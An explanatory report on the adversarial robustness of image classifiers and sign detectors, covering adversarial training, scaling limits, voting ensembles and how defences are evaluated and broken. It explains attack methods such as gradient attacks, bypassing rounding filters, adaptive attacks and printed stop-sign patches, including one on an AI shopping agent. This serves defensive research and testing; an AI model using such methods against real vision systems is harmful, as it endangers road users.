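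Random noise also gives training little reason to fix the weakness. If the model learns by minimising its squared error, adding random noise $n$ of 8 levels to every value changes the average error to

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(w\cdot(x+n)-y)^2\right] = (w\cdot x-y)^2 + \varepsilon^2\sum_i w_i^2.$$

With these weights, the extra term is only 0.0003. The worst perturbation of the same size would add at least 0.92, about 3,000 times as much. Ordinary augmentation is more varied than this noise, but it also uses a fixed set of transformations that doesn't depend on the model's weights.

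Improving a model's robustness to adversarial perturbations may do little for its robustness to everyday image changes, and vice versa. In the AugMix tests, adversarial training reduced the average error on corrupted images only from 29.0% to 27.2%. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (2026) found that a version of CLIP hardened against adversarial perturbations did worse than standard CLIP on difficult natural images. Hendrycks and Dietterich found that Adversarial Logit Pairing, a defence that attackers had already beaten, still made models much steadier under everyday changes.

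### Do very broadly trained models hold up?

Gradient attacks still work on models with very broad training. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (Fox, Buchanan and Papadopoulos, 2025) tested projected gradient descent on two vision-language models, LLaVA-1.5 and Llama 3.2 Vision, and both answered questions about images less accurately. Llama was less accurate than LLaVA before the attack, but its accuracy fell less, so higher accuracy without an attack didn't mean better resistance.

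*Attacking Attention of Foundation Models Disrupts Downstream Tasks* (2025) describes an attack on a shared vision model that developers build other systems on. The perturbation makes the model concentrate on irrelevant parts of the image. It reduced performance on several tasks, and the attacker didn't need to know which task the model would perform.

Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, measured the effect of more data across 36 models, trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. They used changes that don't depend on the model, including colour shifts, geometric masks and artistic styles. The average attack success rate per image, in percent, roughly followed

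$$\text{ASR} = 55.5 - 3.16\,\log_{10}(\text{number of training images}).$$

By this formula, the rate falls from about 36% with the smallest training set to 23% with the largest. Much of that gain may come from model size, since larger models usually train on more data. When the team separated the two effects, ten times as much data reduced the rate by only about half a percentage point, while a model ten times as large reduced it by 12.5 percentage points.

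The best model, DINOv2-G, had a rate of 10.3% after training on 142 million carefully selected images. Models trained on about 155 times as many web images did nearly as well. This suggests that selection matters more than volume, although model design also varied. The formula may not apply to gradient attacks, which were left for future work and would probably succeed more often.

### How much data would robustness take?

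Learning to resist attacks can require far more examples than ordinary learning. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) proves this for a simple kind of data, whatever the training method or type of model.

We can see why with two classes of noisy images. Let the typical image of one class be $\theta$, a list of $d$ values that are each +1 or −1, and let the typical image of the other be $-\theta$. Each image has random noise of size $\sigma$ added to every value. A learner estimates $\theta$ by reversing the signs in the second class and averaging $n$ examples, which leaves an error of about $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$ in each value.

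On an ordinary new image, these errors mostly cancel out when the learner adds up the evidence. An attacker with budget $\varepsilon$ can make them all count in the same direction, for a total of roughly $\varepsilon d\sigma/\sqrt{n}$. The true pattern contributes $d$, so the learner can resist the attack only if

$$\frac{\varepsilon\sigma}{\sqrt{n}} \lesssim 1, \quad \text{or} \quad n \gtrsim \varepsilon^2\sigma^2.$$

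One example can be enough for ordinary learning if the noise level $\sigma$ is well below $d^{1/4}$, where $d$ is the input dimension. When $\sigma$ is near $d^{1/4}$, the number of examples needed for robust learning grows in proportion to $\sqrt{d}$, so larger images need more.

Photographs are much more complicated than this, but Schmidt's team found a similar gap in experiments on popular image datasets. The survey *It Is All About Data* (2023) notes that the number of examples needed depends on how the data are distributed. The result also doesn't show that enough data will make ordinary training robust. Real photographs contain the faint, predictive patterns that Ilyas's team identified, and adding more photographs with the same patterns doesn't train a network to stop using them.

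Extra images are more useful in adversarial training, where each one gives the model new attacks to learn from. Zimmerli and colleagues cite earlier findings that more data, including high-quality generated images, substantially improves this training. Unlabelled photographs can help too, once an existing classifier has labelled them.

### What does variety leave out?

Developers can add only the kinds of variation they think of. Zimmerli's team retrained ResNet-50 on a set in which half the images had coloured geometric masks over them. The retrained model handled new mask shapes and rotations but not new colours, so an attacker would only have to change the colour.

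Combining datasets doesn't fill a gap they all share. Generated images can also carry over gaps from the real photographs they are based on. The street scenes, angles and weather in the Alibaba team's images all come from existing photographs. Li and colleagues warn that their method can put a sign where it would never stand, such as a merge sign far from any slip road, and so teach a detector false associations. Their generator also sometimes adds meaningless small print, because some real signs in its training data had extra text. It can also get a digit wrong, so that the detector learns from a mislabelled speed limit.

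Broad data can introduce weaknesses, as CLIP's reliance on written words shows. Zhao and colleagues also found that their sign-trained CLIP scored 95.5% when it compared images with the names of signs, but only 67.4% when they added descriptions of where each sign appears and what it requires. Training with the descriptions raised the score to 95.8%. Data from the open web also gives outsiders more opportunities to plant a backdoor trigger.

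### Are several different models safer than one?

If different models make different mistakes, an attacker has to fool more than one. Suppose an attack has probability $p$ of fooling each of three models, and the models fail independently. The probability that it fools a majority is

$$3p^2 - 2p^3.$$

An attack that fools each model 30% of the time then fools the majority 21.6% of the time, a modest improvement. If it fools each model 70% of the time, it fools the majority 78.4% of the time, so voting makes the system easier to fool.

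Other rules make one kind of attack harder and another easier. If the system reports a sign whenever any of the three models detects one, a hiding attack with a 30% chance against each model succeeds only 2.7% of the time, while an appearing attack with the same chance succeeds 65.7% of the time. Requiring all three models to agree swaps those figures.

However, models often don't fail independently. An attack that Goodfellow's team built on one of twelve similar networks usually fooled the networks' combined answer, and the false stop sign from Ma's team fooled several detectors not used to design it. But the stickers that worked on one of the cars in Wang's study failed on the others, so commercial systems may differ more than public models do. An attacker who knows all the models can also design one perturbation against their combined scores.

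Stevinson's team found in small networks that training data also affects how often attacks transfer between models, so different designs may not be enough to make models fail differently. Two sign readers from different suppliers may have been trained on the same public datasets or built from the same pretrained vision model. A manufacturer that wants a second model as a safeguard should ask each supplier what data and pretrained model it used, and test both models on the same attacks to see how often both fail.

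## What does training on adversarial examples achieve, and at what cost?

Even varied training images rarely contain the changes that would most damage a model's accuracy. Adversarial training creates those changes by attacking the current model at each step, then trains the model on the altered images. The best models trained this way label about three in four small photographs correctly under a standard attack, while an ordinary model gets almost none right. But the training also makes them less accurate on unaltered images, and they often fail against kinds of change it didn't include.

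### A contest inside the training loop

Madry's team wrote adversarial training as a minimum wrapped around a maximum:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\leq\varepsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\right]$$

The inner part takes an image $x$ with label $y$ and looks for the perturbation $\delta$, within the budget $\varepsilon$, that makes the loss $L$ as high as possible. The outer part adjusts the weights $\theta$ so that this worst loss is as low as possible on average. Here is one round, with the attack settings from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024):

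1. The software draws a batch of labelled images and adds a random perturbation to each.
2. It takes ten steps of projected gradient descent on each image. Every step moves each pixel value by 2 brightness levels, and the total change stays within 8.
3. It calculates the loss on the altered images, using their original labels.
4. It adjusts the weights slightly to lower that loss, throws the perturbations away and draws the next batch.

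The perturbations have to be fresh because each adjustment of the weights changes which ones do the most harm.

A linear model shows what this does to the weights. If the model learns by minimising its squared error, the inner maximum has an exact solution:

$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\leq\varepsilon}\big(w\cdot(x+\delta)-y\big)^2=\Big(|w\cdot x-y|+\varepsilon\sum_i|w_i|\Big)^2$$

For the model with 3,072 weights of ±0.01, the extra term $\varepsilon\sum_i|w_i|$ is 0.96, whereas random noise of the same size added only 0.0003 to the error. The larger term strongly pushes the weights down during training, starting with those that contribute little to the right answer. This protects the model, but it also removes faint patterns that were helping it on ordinary images.

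Attack steps account for most of the computation in adversarial training. If running an image through the network once counts as one unit, an ordinary training step takes about three units, one for the run and two for calculating the gradient with respect to the weights. An attack step takes about two, because it needs only the gradient with respect to the image. Ten attack steps and one training step therefore take 23 units, nearly eight times as much as ordinary training. Bartoldson and colleagues counted 27 units, or nine times as much, for the variant they used.

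That variant is called TRADES. It has one term for accuracy and another for steadiness:

$$L\big(f_\theta(x),y\big)+\beta\,\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\leq\varepsilon}\text{KL}\big(f_\theta(x)\,\|\,f_\theta(x+\delta)\big)$$

The first term rewards the model for labelling the unaltered image correctly. The second penalises any difference between the model's probabilities for the original and the attacked copy, using KL, a standard measure of that difference. Raising $\beta$, which Bartoldson's team set to 5, generally increases robustness but lowers clean accuracy. Under some settings, according to *Auto-ART* (2026), TRADES makes the gradient less useful to an attacker without removing the weakness, so a model can look more robust than it is.

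### How robust are the best models?

Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared 186 robust models with ordinary ones. The robust models come from RobustBench, a public ranking that tests every entry with the same set of four attacks. The "most robust model" in each row below is the one with the highest robust accuracy:

| Images and budget | All robust models, average clean / robust accuracy | Most robust model, clean / robust accuracy | Average gap in clean accuracy to an ordinary model of matched design |
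|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8 of 255 levels per value | 87.5% / 53.4% | 93.6% / 75.3% | 7.6 points |
| CIFAR-100, 8 of 255 levels per value | 66.6% / 32.1% | 75.1% / 44.8% | 17.5 points |
| ImageNet, 4 of 255 levels per value | 73.1% / 46.7% | 78.8% / 62.1% | 8.5 points |
| CIFAR-10, total length of change up to 0.5 | 91.8% / 76.4% | 95.5% / 87.3% | 3.5 points |

CIFAR-100 is a collection like CIFAR-10 but with 100 classes. The budget in the last row limits the overall size of the change, not the change to each pixel value.

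The gaps are approximate because, for about half the models, Bunzel found no published accuracy for an ordinary network of exactly the same design and used a related network's instead. Among exact matches only, the average gaps range from 4.0 to 14.0 points.

These figures may also understate the accuracy lost on clean images, because about a quarter of the robust CIFAR-10 models were trained on extra data, and an ordinary network given the same data might do better than its published score. On the other hand, the averages include models from as far back as 2018, which may overstate the loss. The ten most robust CIFAR-10 models average 93.7% accuracy on clean images, 5.9 points behind the best ordinary model of any design. The top ten are 21.2 points behind on CIFAR-100 and 13.1 points behind on ImageNet.

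### Can more data and bigger models close the gap?

A small network trained only on CIFAR-10's 50,000 photographs scores far below the top of that table. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports 85.0% clean and 44.3% robust accuracy for such a network after standard adversarial training. Adding the paper's method, which rescales signals inside the network, raised robust accuracy to 47.3%. Larger networks and far more images account for most of the remaining gap to 75%.

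Those images come from image generators. Schmidt's team had shown that robust learning can need many more examples than ordinary learning, and generators can supply unlimited examples. Bartoldson's team trained its best network on seven generated images for every real one, about 500 million training samples in all. The network reached 93.7% clean and 73.7% robust accuracy, a record at the time. Another of the team's networks, trained only on generated images, reached 71.7% robust accuracy.

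To find out how far this could go, the team trained networks of eight sizes on datasets of different sizes and qualities, and fitted a formula to the loss under attack. If the generated pictures matched real ones perfectly, the formula would be

$$L=\frac{6.69}{N^{0.24}}+\frac{9.89}{D^{0.23}}+0.48,$$

where $N$ is the number of weights in the network and $D$ is the number of training images. Making either one ten times larger removes a little over 40% of its own term. The 0.48 never goes away. The team also found that robust accuracy is roughly $1.26-0.75L$, so even an infinitely large network with infinite data would stop at about 90%. With pictures from one of the better generators the team used, the constant is 0.56, and the same conversion gives a ceiling of about 84%.

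Getting near 90% isn't practical either. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that it would take $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading chips of 2024. That is hundreds of millions of times the computation used to train their best network.

#### People get some of these pictures wrong too

Three of the researchers then tried to label the 2,629 test images that still fooled their best network, and got about 64% right on average. If people labelled all the other attacked images correctly, their overall accuracy would be 90.5%, almost exactly the predicted ceiling.

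The team judged 727 of the images "invalid", meaning they no longer clearly showed the labelled object. In 39% of these, most of the people saw the same wrong object as the network. Excluding the invalid images raises the network's robust accuracy to 79.5%.

So a change of 8 brightness levels isn't always harmless on a picture of 32 by 32 pixels, and part of the remaining gap comes from a fault in the test. But the close match between the two 90% figures may be partly luck. The human figure comes from only three members of the research team, who also mislabelled some of the unaltered pictures. The predicted ceiling comes from extending a curve far beyond the measurements, for one family of networks on one collection of tiny photographs. We can't infer the limit for road signs from either figure, because road signs are usually larger in the image and designed to look different from each other.

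#### Progress since 2024

The record on Bunzel's list is only 1.6 points above the score of Bartoldson's team, and the network that set it has the same design as theirs plus an extra processing step. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) builds on Bartoldson's network and still lists it as first on CIFAR-10. This fits the prediction of slow gains, but the newest model on the list dates from 2024, so researchers may have stopped submitting entries.

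Habibi, Ziu and colleagues (2026), in *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*, report 76.6% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 for a network trained without adversarial examples. Its units behave like linked oscillators, each pulled towards the state of its neighbours, which may stop a small disturbance from growing. Before training on labels, the network was trained to predict one altered view of an image from another. Without this pretraining, its robust accuracy was 65.0%, while a standard network with the same pretraining had almost none.

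The figure isn't directly comparable with Bunzel's. The oscillators start in random states, so an attacker has to average over many runs; the test used 20. Clean accuracy is also lower than that of the large adversarially trained networks. If the result holds under attacks by other researchers, the main advantage will be that the system takes much less computation to train.

Another option for vision-language models may be to spend more computation on each answer. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) found that this can make them considerably more robust, but only if their training has prepared them to use the extra computation.

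### Protection against one change may not cover another

All of these scores depend on the budget. A limit of 8 levels per value and a limit of 0.5 on total length each allow changes that the other forbids. Changing all 3,072 values by 8 levels gives a total length of 1.74, well over the second limit. Under the second limit, an attacker can change a single value by half the brightness range, which is 16 times the first limit.

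Stickers differ even more from the examples that most of these models train on. In the linear model, a sticker of 8 by 8 pixels covers a sixteenth of the image. If it moves each value underneath by half the brightness range in the harmful direction, it shifts the score by $192\times0.01\times0.5=0.96$. Changing every value in the image by 8 levels shifts the score by about the same amount, but a model trained only on such faint changes has had no training on large changes confined to a small area.

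Researchers increasingly test whether adversarial training also protects against perturbations it didn't cover. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) trains image classifiers against one type of perturbation budget, then tests them on three types and on everyday corruption such as blur.

#### Detectors that resist patches on one object

In *AdROD*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026) report the clearest test on driving scenes. They trained a YOLO detector on stop signs carrying adversarial patches, then tested it with patches on other objects. The table gives attack success rates per image. An attack succeeded if the detector missed the object, mislabelled it or drew its box in the wrong place.

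| Object with a patch | Ordinary detector | Detector trained on stop-sign patches |
|---|---|---|
| Stop sign (four kinds of patch) | 37.5% to 85.1% | 9.3% to 19.0% |
| Traffic light (two kinds) | 44.3% and 72.9% | 23.4% and 48.3% |
| Car (two kinds) | 91.3% and 86.8% | 61.4% and 50.4% |
| Person (two kinds) | 68.5% and 58.7% | 67.6% and 64.6% |

The training worked very well for stop signs and partly carried over to traffic lights and cars. It did not help with people, and one of the two patches on people became slightly more effective.

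The same pattern appeared outdoors, when the team printed a patch, stuck it on a real stop sign and drove towards it from 20 metres away. Between 8 and 4 metres from the sign, the ordinary detector failed in every frame. The detector trained on stop-sign patches resisted about as well as the team's own defence, which let the attack through in 2.5% to 5.8% of frames, but a detector trained on patched people did much worse.

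The stop-sign results probably overstate how well adversarial training works. Wu's team designed the patches in the table against the ordinary detector, and patches designed against the hardened one would probably succeed more often. The other rows may understate how well it works, since a developer could train on patches for many kinds of object at once, which the team didn't try. The team's own defence uses a changing set of randomly generated detectors and no adversarial examples in training. It held every attack in the table to between 8.8% and 28.8%, though its continuous form needs about 13 times the computation of a single detector.

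Even when adversarial training helps, attacks can still succeed often. *Stealthy in Semantics, Antagonistic in Space* (2026) describes a patch attack on detectors that combine ordinary and infrared images of vehicles seen from drones. Adversarial training cut the attack's success rate from 78.4% to 52.1%. Two other defences, which try to clean up the image or the signals inside the network, left it above 73%.

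#### Signs that look worn

In *Adversarial Wear and Tear*, Irshad, Lee and colleagues (2025) attacked sign classifiers with damage that looks natural. They trained an image generator on photographs of clean and damaged signs so it could add fading, cracks or dirt to any sign. A search then varied the damage until the classifier misclassified the sign.

The team retrained the classifiers after adding this damage to half the training images. On one collection of signs, accuracy under attack rose from 4.6% to 50.7%, and on another from 1.3% to 36.4%. An attacker would still succeed about half the time on the first collection and nearly two-thirds of the time on the second.

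After retraining, accuracy on clean signs rose from 96.5% to 98.0% on the first collection and stayed at 99.6% on the second, with no sign of the usual loss. The rise amounts to only about nine of 604 test images, so it could be chance. The retrained classifier also read 95.4% of real, naturally worn signs correctly, compared with 90.1% for the original and 93.4% for one trained on standard blur, fog and noise. Training on this kind of damage is useful in itself because real signs fade and crack, whereas very few carry a pixel pattern tuned to one network.

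#### Driving models

Researchers have also applied adversarial training to other parts of a driving system. The survey *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) lists versions for lane detection and for dividing a scene into road, pavement and so on. It also describes versions for CLIP-type image networks, meant to make every system built on the hardened network robust as well.

Adversarial training is harder for models that go from camera images to a planned path. *Module-wise Adaptive Adversarial Training for End-to-end Autonomous Driving* (2024) tested a model called VAD. Under a one-step gradient attack, the model had an error score of 0.96 without adversarial training. Five existing forms of adversarial training raised the score to between 1.30 and 1.37. The paper's own method, which also perturbs the model's information about objects, the map, motion and the plan, lowered it to 0.94. That is a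 tiny gain for a lot of extra training, and the other five results show that methods designed for classifiers can increase a driving system's error under attack.

An error score on recorded images also can't show what happens when a steering error changes the next image. *AD$^2$* (2026) reports that there has been very little research on robustness in such a closed loop. Some driving papers describe closed-loop training but use "adversarial training" in another sense. In *From Attacks to Curricula* (2026), the adversary is a dangerous traffic situation, and a better choice of situations cut the crash rate by 26% relative to a simpler version of the same training. Such training may well make a car safer, but it doesn't teach the vision system to resist perturbations such as stickers.

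### Better tools for attackers

A robust model can also help an attacker. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) trained 36 network designs adversarially and found that attacks built on these models transfer better to other models than attacks built on normally trained ones. One possible explanation is that adversarial training removes the quirks of a single network and leaves features that many networks share, so an attack has to target those shared features and therefore fools more models.

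The finding matters for cars on sale because attacks on them depend on transfer. The paper tested digital images with a budget of 16 levels, twice the usual, so it doesn't show that stickers would transfer better to a vehicle. Still, anyone testing a closed system should include a robust model among the stand-ins. Attacks made on robust networks are also more likely to confuse people, as the invalid images showed.

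### Does robustness have to cost accuracy?

Bunzel cites theoretical work from 2019 in which Tsipras and colleagues argued that the loss is built into some kinds of data. Suppose a classifier must tell two kinds of sign apart, and a sign's outline gives the right answer 95% of the time. Each of 3,072 pixel values also carries a faint hint, about 5% as strong as the noise in that value. Averaging the hints gives the right answer 99.9% of the time, so an ordinary classifier will rely on them. An attacker can reverse every hint by shifting each value by about a tenth of the noise level, which leaves the outline intact.

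After the attack, the hints on a stop sign look exactly like those on a speed limit sign. A classifier that follows the hints whenever they contradict the outline is now nearly always wrong. One that ignores the hints is right 95% of the time with or without an attack. If $p$ is the reliability of the outline, Tsipras's team proved that no classifier can do better than

$$\text{robust accuracy}\leq\frac{p}{1-p}\,\big(1-\text{clean accuracy}\big).$$

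With $p=0.95$, a classifier that gets 99% of clean signs right can't get more than 19% right under attack.

The proof is sound, but it applies only to data of this kind, and the result depends heavily on $p$. If the outline were right 99.9% of the time, a classifier could reach 99.9% on both measures. Because road signs have distinctive shapes and colours to help people recognise them at a glance, their unavoidable loss may be much smaller than that for CIFAR-100, whose classes include several kinds of tree and fish that are hard to tell apart in a tiny picture.

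Other researchers have argued that a better definition of robustness or better training can remove the conflict between robustness and accuracy. Results on CIFAR-10 partly support them. Robust models published in 2018 averaged 87.1% accuracy on clean images, compared with 93.2% for those from 2023 and 91.4% for those from 2024. The robust model that comes closest to the best ordinary model combines a robust classifier with an ordinary one, and is still 4.3 points less accurate.

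Yet only two of the 184 models that Bunzel could match beat their ordinary counterparts, both by 0.4 points. One of these comparisons used a related design, and the other used an ordinary ImageNet network trained with an older recipe. Habibi's team found the same trade-off without any adversarial training, since giving the oscillators more freedom improved clean accuracy and sharply reduced robustness. Every current method seems to lose some accuracy on photographs. We don't know how much of that loss is necessary, and the theory doesn't imply that a sign reader has to lose as much.

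### What would the loss mean for a car?

Suppose a share $q$ of the signs a car meets carry an attack, and a mistake on an attacked sign does $w$ times as much harm as an ordinary mistake. Let $a_0$ and $r_0$ be the clean and robust accuracy of the ordinary model, and $a_1$ and $r_1$ those of the robust one. The robust model does less harm overall if

$$q\,w\,(r_1-r_0)>(1-q)(a_0-a_1).$$

Suppose adversarial training lowers a model's clean accuracy by 2 points and raises its robust accuracy from zero to 75%, which is close to the best case on CIFAR-10. If all mistakes are equally harmful, the robust model does less harm than the standard one only when more than one sign in 39 is attacked. If one sign in a million is attacked, a mistake on an attacked sign would have to be about 27,000 times as harmful as an ordinary one for the two models to do equal harm.

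Real driving is more complicated than this. A car's camera captures each sign in many frames, so lower accuracy per image may matter little if later frames correct the mistake. An attacker can also choose the sign and the place, so the mistakes could be far worse than average. But with no documented attack on a public road, it is hard to justify a model that is noticeably less accurate on unaltered signs. Gilmer's team had the same doubt about this trade-off.

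Adversarial training can also make a detector worse at finding objects other than signs. After Wu's team trained a detector on stop-sign patches, it found 50.3% of the objects in a standard collection of everyday photographs, down from 51.5%. It also raised more false alarms, and the additional objects it missed could include pedestrians. *IPG* (2025) tries to limit such losses by keeping half the training images free of patches.

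A manufacturer can avoid much of the dilemma by choosing which changes to train against. Wear, dirt and glare occur naturally on roads, so finding the versions that fool the model and training on them can help even without an attacker, as Irshad's team found for worn signs. Training against faint pixel patterns is harder to justify for a roadside camera, because an attacker beside the road can't produce them.

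## What can adversarial testing show, and what can it not?

Developers usually check a hardened vision system by attacking it. A successful attack proves that the system has a weakness, at least under the conditions of the test, but a failed attack shows only that this attack failed. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) describes this as an asymmetry in which an attacker needs only one way past a defence, while a defender has to show that no attack can succeed. Testing can never show that, and mathematical proofs can do so only within narrow limits.

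### What do 300 clean trials prove?

Suppose a tester shows a sign reader 300 signs picked at random from ordinary traffic, and it reads all of them correctly. If the true failure rate is $p$, the chance of 300 correct readings in a row is $(1-p)^{300}$. Setting this to 5% gives

$$(1-p)^{300}=0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p\approx 0.0099.$$

If a vision system makes no errors in about 300 trials, the tester can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below about 1%. The limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials, so it takes about three million trials without an error to show a rate below one in a million.

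This holds only for signs picked in the same way as the first 300. If the tester worked in July, the result is little evidence of how the system performs in snow, and none of how it performs against an opponent who chooses the input. The simple linear model, for example, could pass as many random trials as anyone could practically run and still fail after a single gradient step.

Adversarial testing searches for inputs that make a vision system fail, instead of drawing test inputs at random. But a poor search can miss these inputs, so finding none doesn't prove that the system is robust.

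### Gradients that mislead the attack

A filter might round every pixel value to the nearest multiple of 16 before the classifier receives the image. Rounding usually removes a very slight change to a value, so the calculated gradient is zero and projected gradient descent has no direction to follow. A tester would see the attack fail and might conclude that the filter works.

The filter hides the direction of the weakness but leaves the weakness in place. Raising every value by 8 levels pushes half of them up to the next multiple of 16, and those values then count as 16 levels higher, so the average shift is still 8. If the attacker moves each value in the harmful direction, the linear model's score still changes by about 0.96.

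Getting around such a filter is easy. Write $g$ for the filter and $f$ for the classifier. Since $g(x)$ is close to $x$, the attacker can use

$$\nabla_x f(g(x)) \approx \nabla_z f(z)\big|_{z=g(x)}.$$

The attacker passes the image through the real filter but calculates the gradients as if the filter had left it unchanged. These gradients are slightly wrong at each step but accurate enough to guide the attack over many steps.

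Athalye and colleagues call this problem "obfuscated gradients" and found three sources of it. Some defences use operations, such as rounding, that have no useful gradient. Others add randomness, so the gradient differs on every run and the attacker has to average it over many runs, a method called expectation over transformation. A third group passes the image through such a long chain of calculations that the gradient shrinks to almost nothing or becomes extremely large.

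"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" examined nine defences accepted at a leading machine-learning conference in 2018, all said to withstand white-box attacks. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients. The paper's attacks broke six of those completely, cutting their accuracy to 0–9%, and broke the seventh partly. The other two defences were forms of adversarial training, and the version from Madry's team kept 47% accuracy.

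Their paper also lists signs that an attack is flawed: one big step beats many small ones, a black-box attack beats a white-box one, or random guessing finds adversarial examples that a gradient-based attack missed. Allowing larger changes to the image should make an attack more successful. With no limit on the change, every attack should succeed, because the attacker could replace the stop sign with a picture of something else. A defence may still be weak even if testing shows none of these problems.

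### Attacks designed for the defence

An adaptive attack is designed with the defence in mind. In *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026), an AI agent works with images of web-shop pages, and one defence compresses each image as a JPEG first. The agent's robust accuracy was 40.0% against an attack designed without knowledge of the compression and 8.3% against an adaptive one. With a defence that added random noise, it fell from 39.6% to 12.1%. The test had only 60 cases, and the adaptive figure counts the worst of several attacks on each page, but neither fully accounts for such a large drop.

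By 2020, nearly all new defences came with some adaptive testing by their own designers. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) picked thirteen of these defences from leading conferences and got past them all. They chose defences that illustrated different ideas, so the result doesn't show how many defences fail in general. But they reported every defence they initially selected, and all thirteen had passed peer review.

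One of the thirteen, called k-winners-take-all, obfuscates gradients on purpose. In each layer, the network keeps only the strongest signals and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image can alter which signals survive, so the loss changes abruptly and its slope at any one point is useless to an attacker. The designers had reported 50.0% robust accuracy for a version that also used adversarial training. Tramèr's team smoothed out the abrupt changes by estimating the average slope around each image from 20,000 randomly altered copies. After 100 steps of this attack, accuracy was 0.16%. Adversarial training alone does far better, so the added defence had made the network less robust.

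Another defence tried to detect attacks by adding noise to an image and measuring how the network's scores changed. Standard attacks produce images whose scores are unusually sensitive to noise or that the network classifies with unusual confidence, and the defence's designers reported detecting 71.4% of these attacks. Tramèr and colleagues instead altered each image until its scores matched those of an ordinary image from another class, and kept the match stable under noise. The defence detected none of their attacks, although it still occasionally flagged ordinary images.

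Most of the designers had tested their defences properly by the standards of the day. A common mistake was to reuse an attack that had beaten an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one. Tramèr's team found that no single strategy would have broken all thirteen defences and concluded that adaptive attacks can't be automated.

*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) describes a "persistent cycle" in which researchers propose defences and others break them. It lists adversarial training among the few defences that have held up.

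### A standard set of four attacks

Designing a new attack for every defence takes expert time, and a careless tester gets a flattering number. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, therefore put together AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning:

1. A version of projected gradient descent that sets its own step size. It starts with large steps, halves them when progress stalls, and goes back to the best point it has found.
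2. The same method with a different measure of error.
3. FAB, a white-box attack that looks for the smallest change that alters the answer.
4. Square Attack, a black-box attack that tries random changes to square patches of the image and keeps the ones that help.

An image counts as correctly classified only if the model withstands all four attacks. The last attack doesn't use gradients, so it can expose a defence that stops the other three only by making their gradients unreliable.

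The different measure of error in the second attack deals with overconfidence. If a network multiplies all its scores by 1,000, its answers stay the same, but it becomes so confident that the usual gradient rounds to zero in the computer's arithmetic. Croce and Hein use a ratio instead:

$$\text{DLR}=-\frac{z_y-\max_{i\neq y}z_i}{z_{(1)}-z_{(3)}}$$

Here $z_y$ is the score of the right label, and $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the highest and third-highest scores. If the right label scores 12 and the next two score 10 and 7, the ratio is $-2/5$, or $-0.4$. Multiplying all the scores by 1,000 leaves it at $-0.4$. The ratio turns positive once a wrong label has the highest score.

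Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 published models. According to *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026), all but one of the 49 defences that involved no randomness had lower robust accuracy than their original papers had reported. The difference was more than 10 percentage points in 13 cases and more than 30 in eight.

RobustBench uses the same four attacks, so Bunzel's figures for adversarially trained models are upper limits too. *Auto-ART* describes a later attack that did better than AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defended models. Croce and Hein present AutoAttack as a minimal test for new defences, not as the strongest possible attack.

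### An image generator as a defence

Diffusion-based purification shows how far a defense's reported accuracy can fall. The method adds noise to the incoming image to drown out faint perturbations, then uses an image generator to remove the noise step by step before the image reaches the classifier. In the paper that introduced it, the method had 70.64% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 against perturbations of up to 8 brightness levels. That was close to the best adversarially trained networks, and it didn't require retraining the classifier.

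To attack this system properly, a tester has to follow the gradient back through every cleaning step. Storing all the intermediate calculations takes a huge amount of memory, so early tests used approximations. Du, Hill and Cai (2026), in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, save only the picture after each step and redo the other calculations when they need them. This is slower but gives the exact gradient. The results for one type of purification were:

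| Test | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| Inventors' own test, with approximate gradients | 70.64% |
| Later attack by other researchers, as they reported it | 46.88% |
| Exact gradients, each image cleaned once | 45.69% |
| Exact gradients, answers averaged over 50 cleanings | 42.75% |

Most of the fall seems to come from the earlier attack rather than from exact gradients. But when Du's team reran that attack and checked the results using their own method, the defence kept 55.49%, so the attack may have been weaker than it looked.

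#### How many tries does the attacker get?

The defence adds different noise each time, so the same altered image may fail once and succeed on the next attempt. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *DiffHammer*, point out that testing each image only once underestimates an attacker who can send it again. An attack that works on 10% of tries succeeds at least once in 20 tries about 88% of the time. Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024), in *DiffBreak*, likewise attribute the defence's good reputation to inaccurate gradients and to tests that randomly clean each image only once. They also argue that the gradient attack mainly affects the generator, causing it to produce misleading images itself.

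Du and colleagues warn of the opposite error. A tester who counts an attack as successful as soon as one random run fails will overstate the attack's strength if the real system averages over many runs.

The right count depends on the product. A website that accepts unlimited uploads gives an attacker unlimited tries, and a car's camera gives the attacker a new try with every frame. If the car remembers signs it has detected, an attacker who wants to hide a sign must succeed in every frame, while one who wants a false sign to appear needs to succeed only once. A randomised defence could therefore help against hiding attacks but make appearing attacks easier.

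AutoAttack, the standard test, can overestimate the robustness of purification, a kind of defence it wasn't built for. *AMRM-Pure* (2026) cites several studies in which this happened because of obfuscated gradients, and instead uses projected gradient descent averaged over repeated cleanings.

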